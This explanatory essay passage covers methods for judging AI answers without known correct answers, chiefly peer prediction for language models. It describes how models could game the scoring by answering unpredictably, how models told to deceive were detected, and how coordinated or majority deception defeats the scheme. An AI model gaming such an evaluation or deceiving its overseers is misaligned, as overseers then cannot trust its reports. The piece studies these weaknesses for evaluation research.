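Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, asked a group made up largely of university students how many times a small circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The most common answer, given by 134 people, was 3, the ratio of the two circumferences. The right answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds one more turn, but only 16 people gave it. The puzzle also appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance exam, and the question's author had the wrong answer.

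Kong and colleagues asked people to answer questions and predict what others would answer. People who work out the right answer have usually noticed the tempting wrong one, but few people who give the wrong answer would think of the right one. For each question, the researchers counted how many people gave each combination of answer and prediction. They then ranked the answers so that, as far as possible, people predicted answers ranked below their own rather than above. The top-ranked answer was right on 134 of 152 questions in mathematics, Go, general knowledge and Chinese pronunciation, while the most popular answer was right on 116. On one question, the right answer ranked first even though only 3 people gave it and 74 gave the most popular wrong answer.

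The ranking assumes that less sophisticated people don't think of the answers that more sophisticated people give. That assumption fails for someone with a fringe theory, who usually knows the standard answer and can predict that others will give it, while few specialists could predict the fringe theory. The method would then rank the fringe theorist above the specialists.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

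*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea, known as peer prediction, to language models. Models could easily exploit a scheme that only asked them to predict one another. As Qiu and colleagues explain in their conference slides, a model could predict the others honestly but answer the question at random, so that the others could not predict its answer.

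They therefore add a separate model, the predictor, which may be much weaker than the models under test. It estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. With A_s and A_t for the answers of models s and t, the score of s is the sum, over all t, of

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

If reading the answer from s raises the predictor's probability for another answer from 20 to 60 percent, s scores log 3, or about 1.1. An uninformative answer scores roughly zero, and a misleading one scores below zero.

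Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by lying if the others are honest. They assume that the predictor reports its probabilities honestly and that all the models start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. They call the second assumption unrealistic, and prove that a large and varied enough group can make up for differing beliefs. The proofs don't cover models that coordinate their lies.

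In experiments, peer prediction using a predictor with 7 billion parameters tended to rank three Llama models in order of size, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Peer prediction was especially good at detecting models told to deceive. When these models were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary AI judge, the judge's scores were worse than guessing, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

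But the scores were a less reliable guide to which answers were correct. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger predictor. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several predictors on tasks with known answers and keeping the best one, so in practice the method still depends on some known answers.

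Shared errors can also make wrong answers score higher than right ones. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive, though a smaller predictor was less susceptible to this. Honest models with a common misconception could have the same effect, because an answer that repeats the misconception helps predict the other models' answers.

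Qiu and colleagues point out a further problem in their slides. If a model has information unconnected to anything the other models or the predictor have, reporting it doesn't help predict any other answer, so the model gets no reward for it. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that a model can never rule out that another has the same information. That may keep the model honest, but an insight that really is unique still gets no reward.

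### Could any of these put a model above the experts?

None of these studies had models and human experts do the same task, so none shows that a model has surpassed people. The requirements for showing this also differ by method.

| Method | What it produces | What a claim about experts would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Proof that some answers are wrong | A separate measure of accuracy |
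| Critique-resilient benchmarking | A ranking of the participants | Experts among the answerers, and critics who find both sides' errors equally well |
| Ruling options out | An accuracy in percent | The experts' accuracy on the same questions |
| Peer prediction | A ranking of the participants | Experts among the participants, and evidence that scores track accuracy in that field |

Consistency checks are useful mainly for refuting claims. If a developer says that a model's bail decisions are beyond criticism, finding one suspect whom the model denies bail but would release if the suspect's criminal record were worse is enough to disprove it. Experts could take the same tests, but a model that contradicted itself less often than they did would not necessarily be more accurate.

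Critique-resilient benchmarking could include experts as answerers without much change. An expert would need only to recognise a specific mistake, as the physicists did when they found errors in their own solutions. But model critics may be better at finding human errors than errors typical of models. Suppose an expert gets 10 percent of questions wrong and the critics catch 90 percent of those errors, while a model gets 20 percent wrong and the critics catch 30 percent. The expert would lose 9 percent of contests and the model only 6 percent, even though the model makes twice as many mistakes. Evaluators could reduce this bias by using experts as critics too.

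Ruling options out gives an estimate of the model's score that evaluators can compare directly with a person's. It could show that a model beats every individual specialist at diagnosing patients from all their fields, which none of them could do well alone. But if the evaluator asked all the specialists about every patient, and they made no mistakes, together they would find the right option. The method therefore estimates the model's score against the answer key the whole panel would produce, so it can't show that the model surpasses the panel.

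Peer prediction is the only one of the four designed to rank an answer that almost everyone rejects above the popular one. Qiu and colleagues suggest in their slides that people could join the models as participants. However, their method scores the full written reasoning, so a person who writes differently from the models might score badly for that reason alone. Asking experts and a model to predict one another's final answers would avoid this. If the model could predict the experts' answers and they couldn't predict its answers, it might, like the students who answered 4, have understood something the others had missed. But a language model learns from human writing, so it could also predict experts by imitating them. Its own answers might be unpredictable only because they were wrong.
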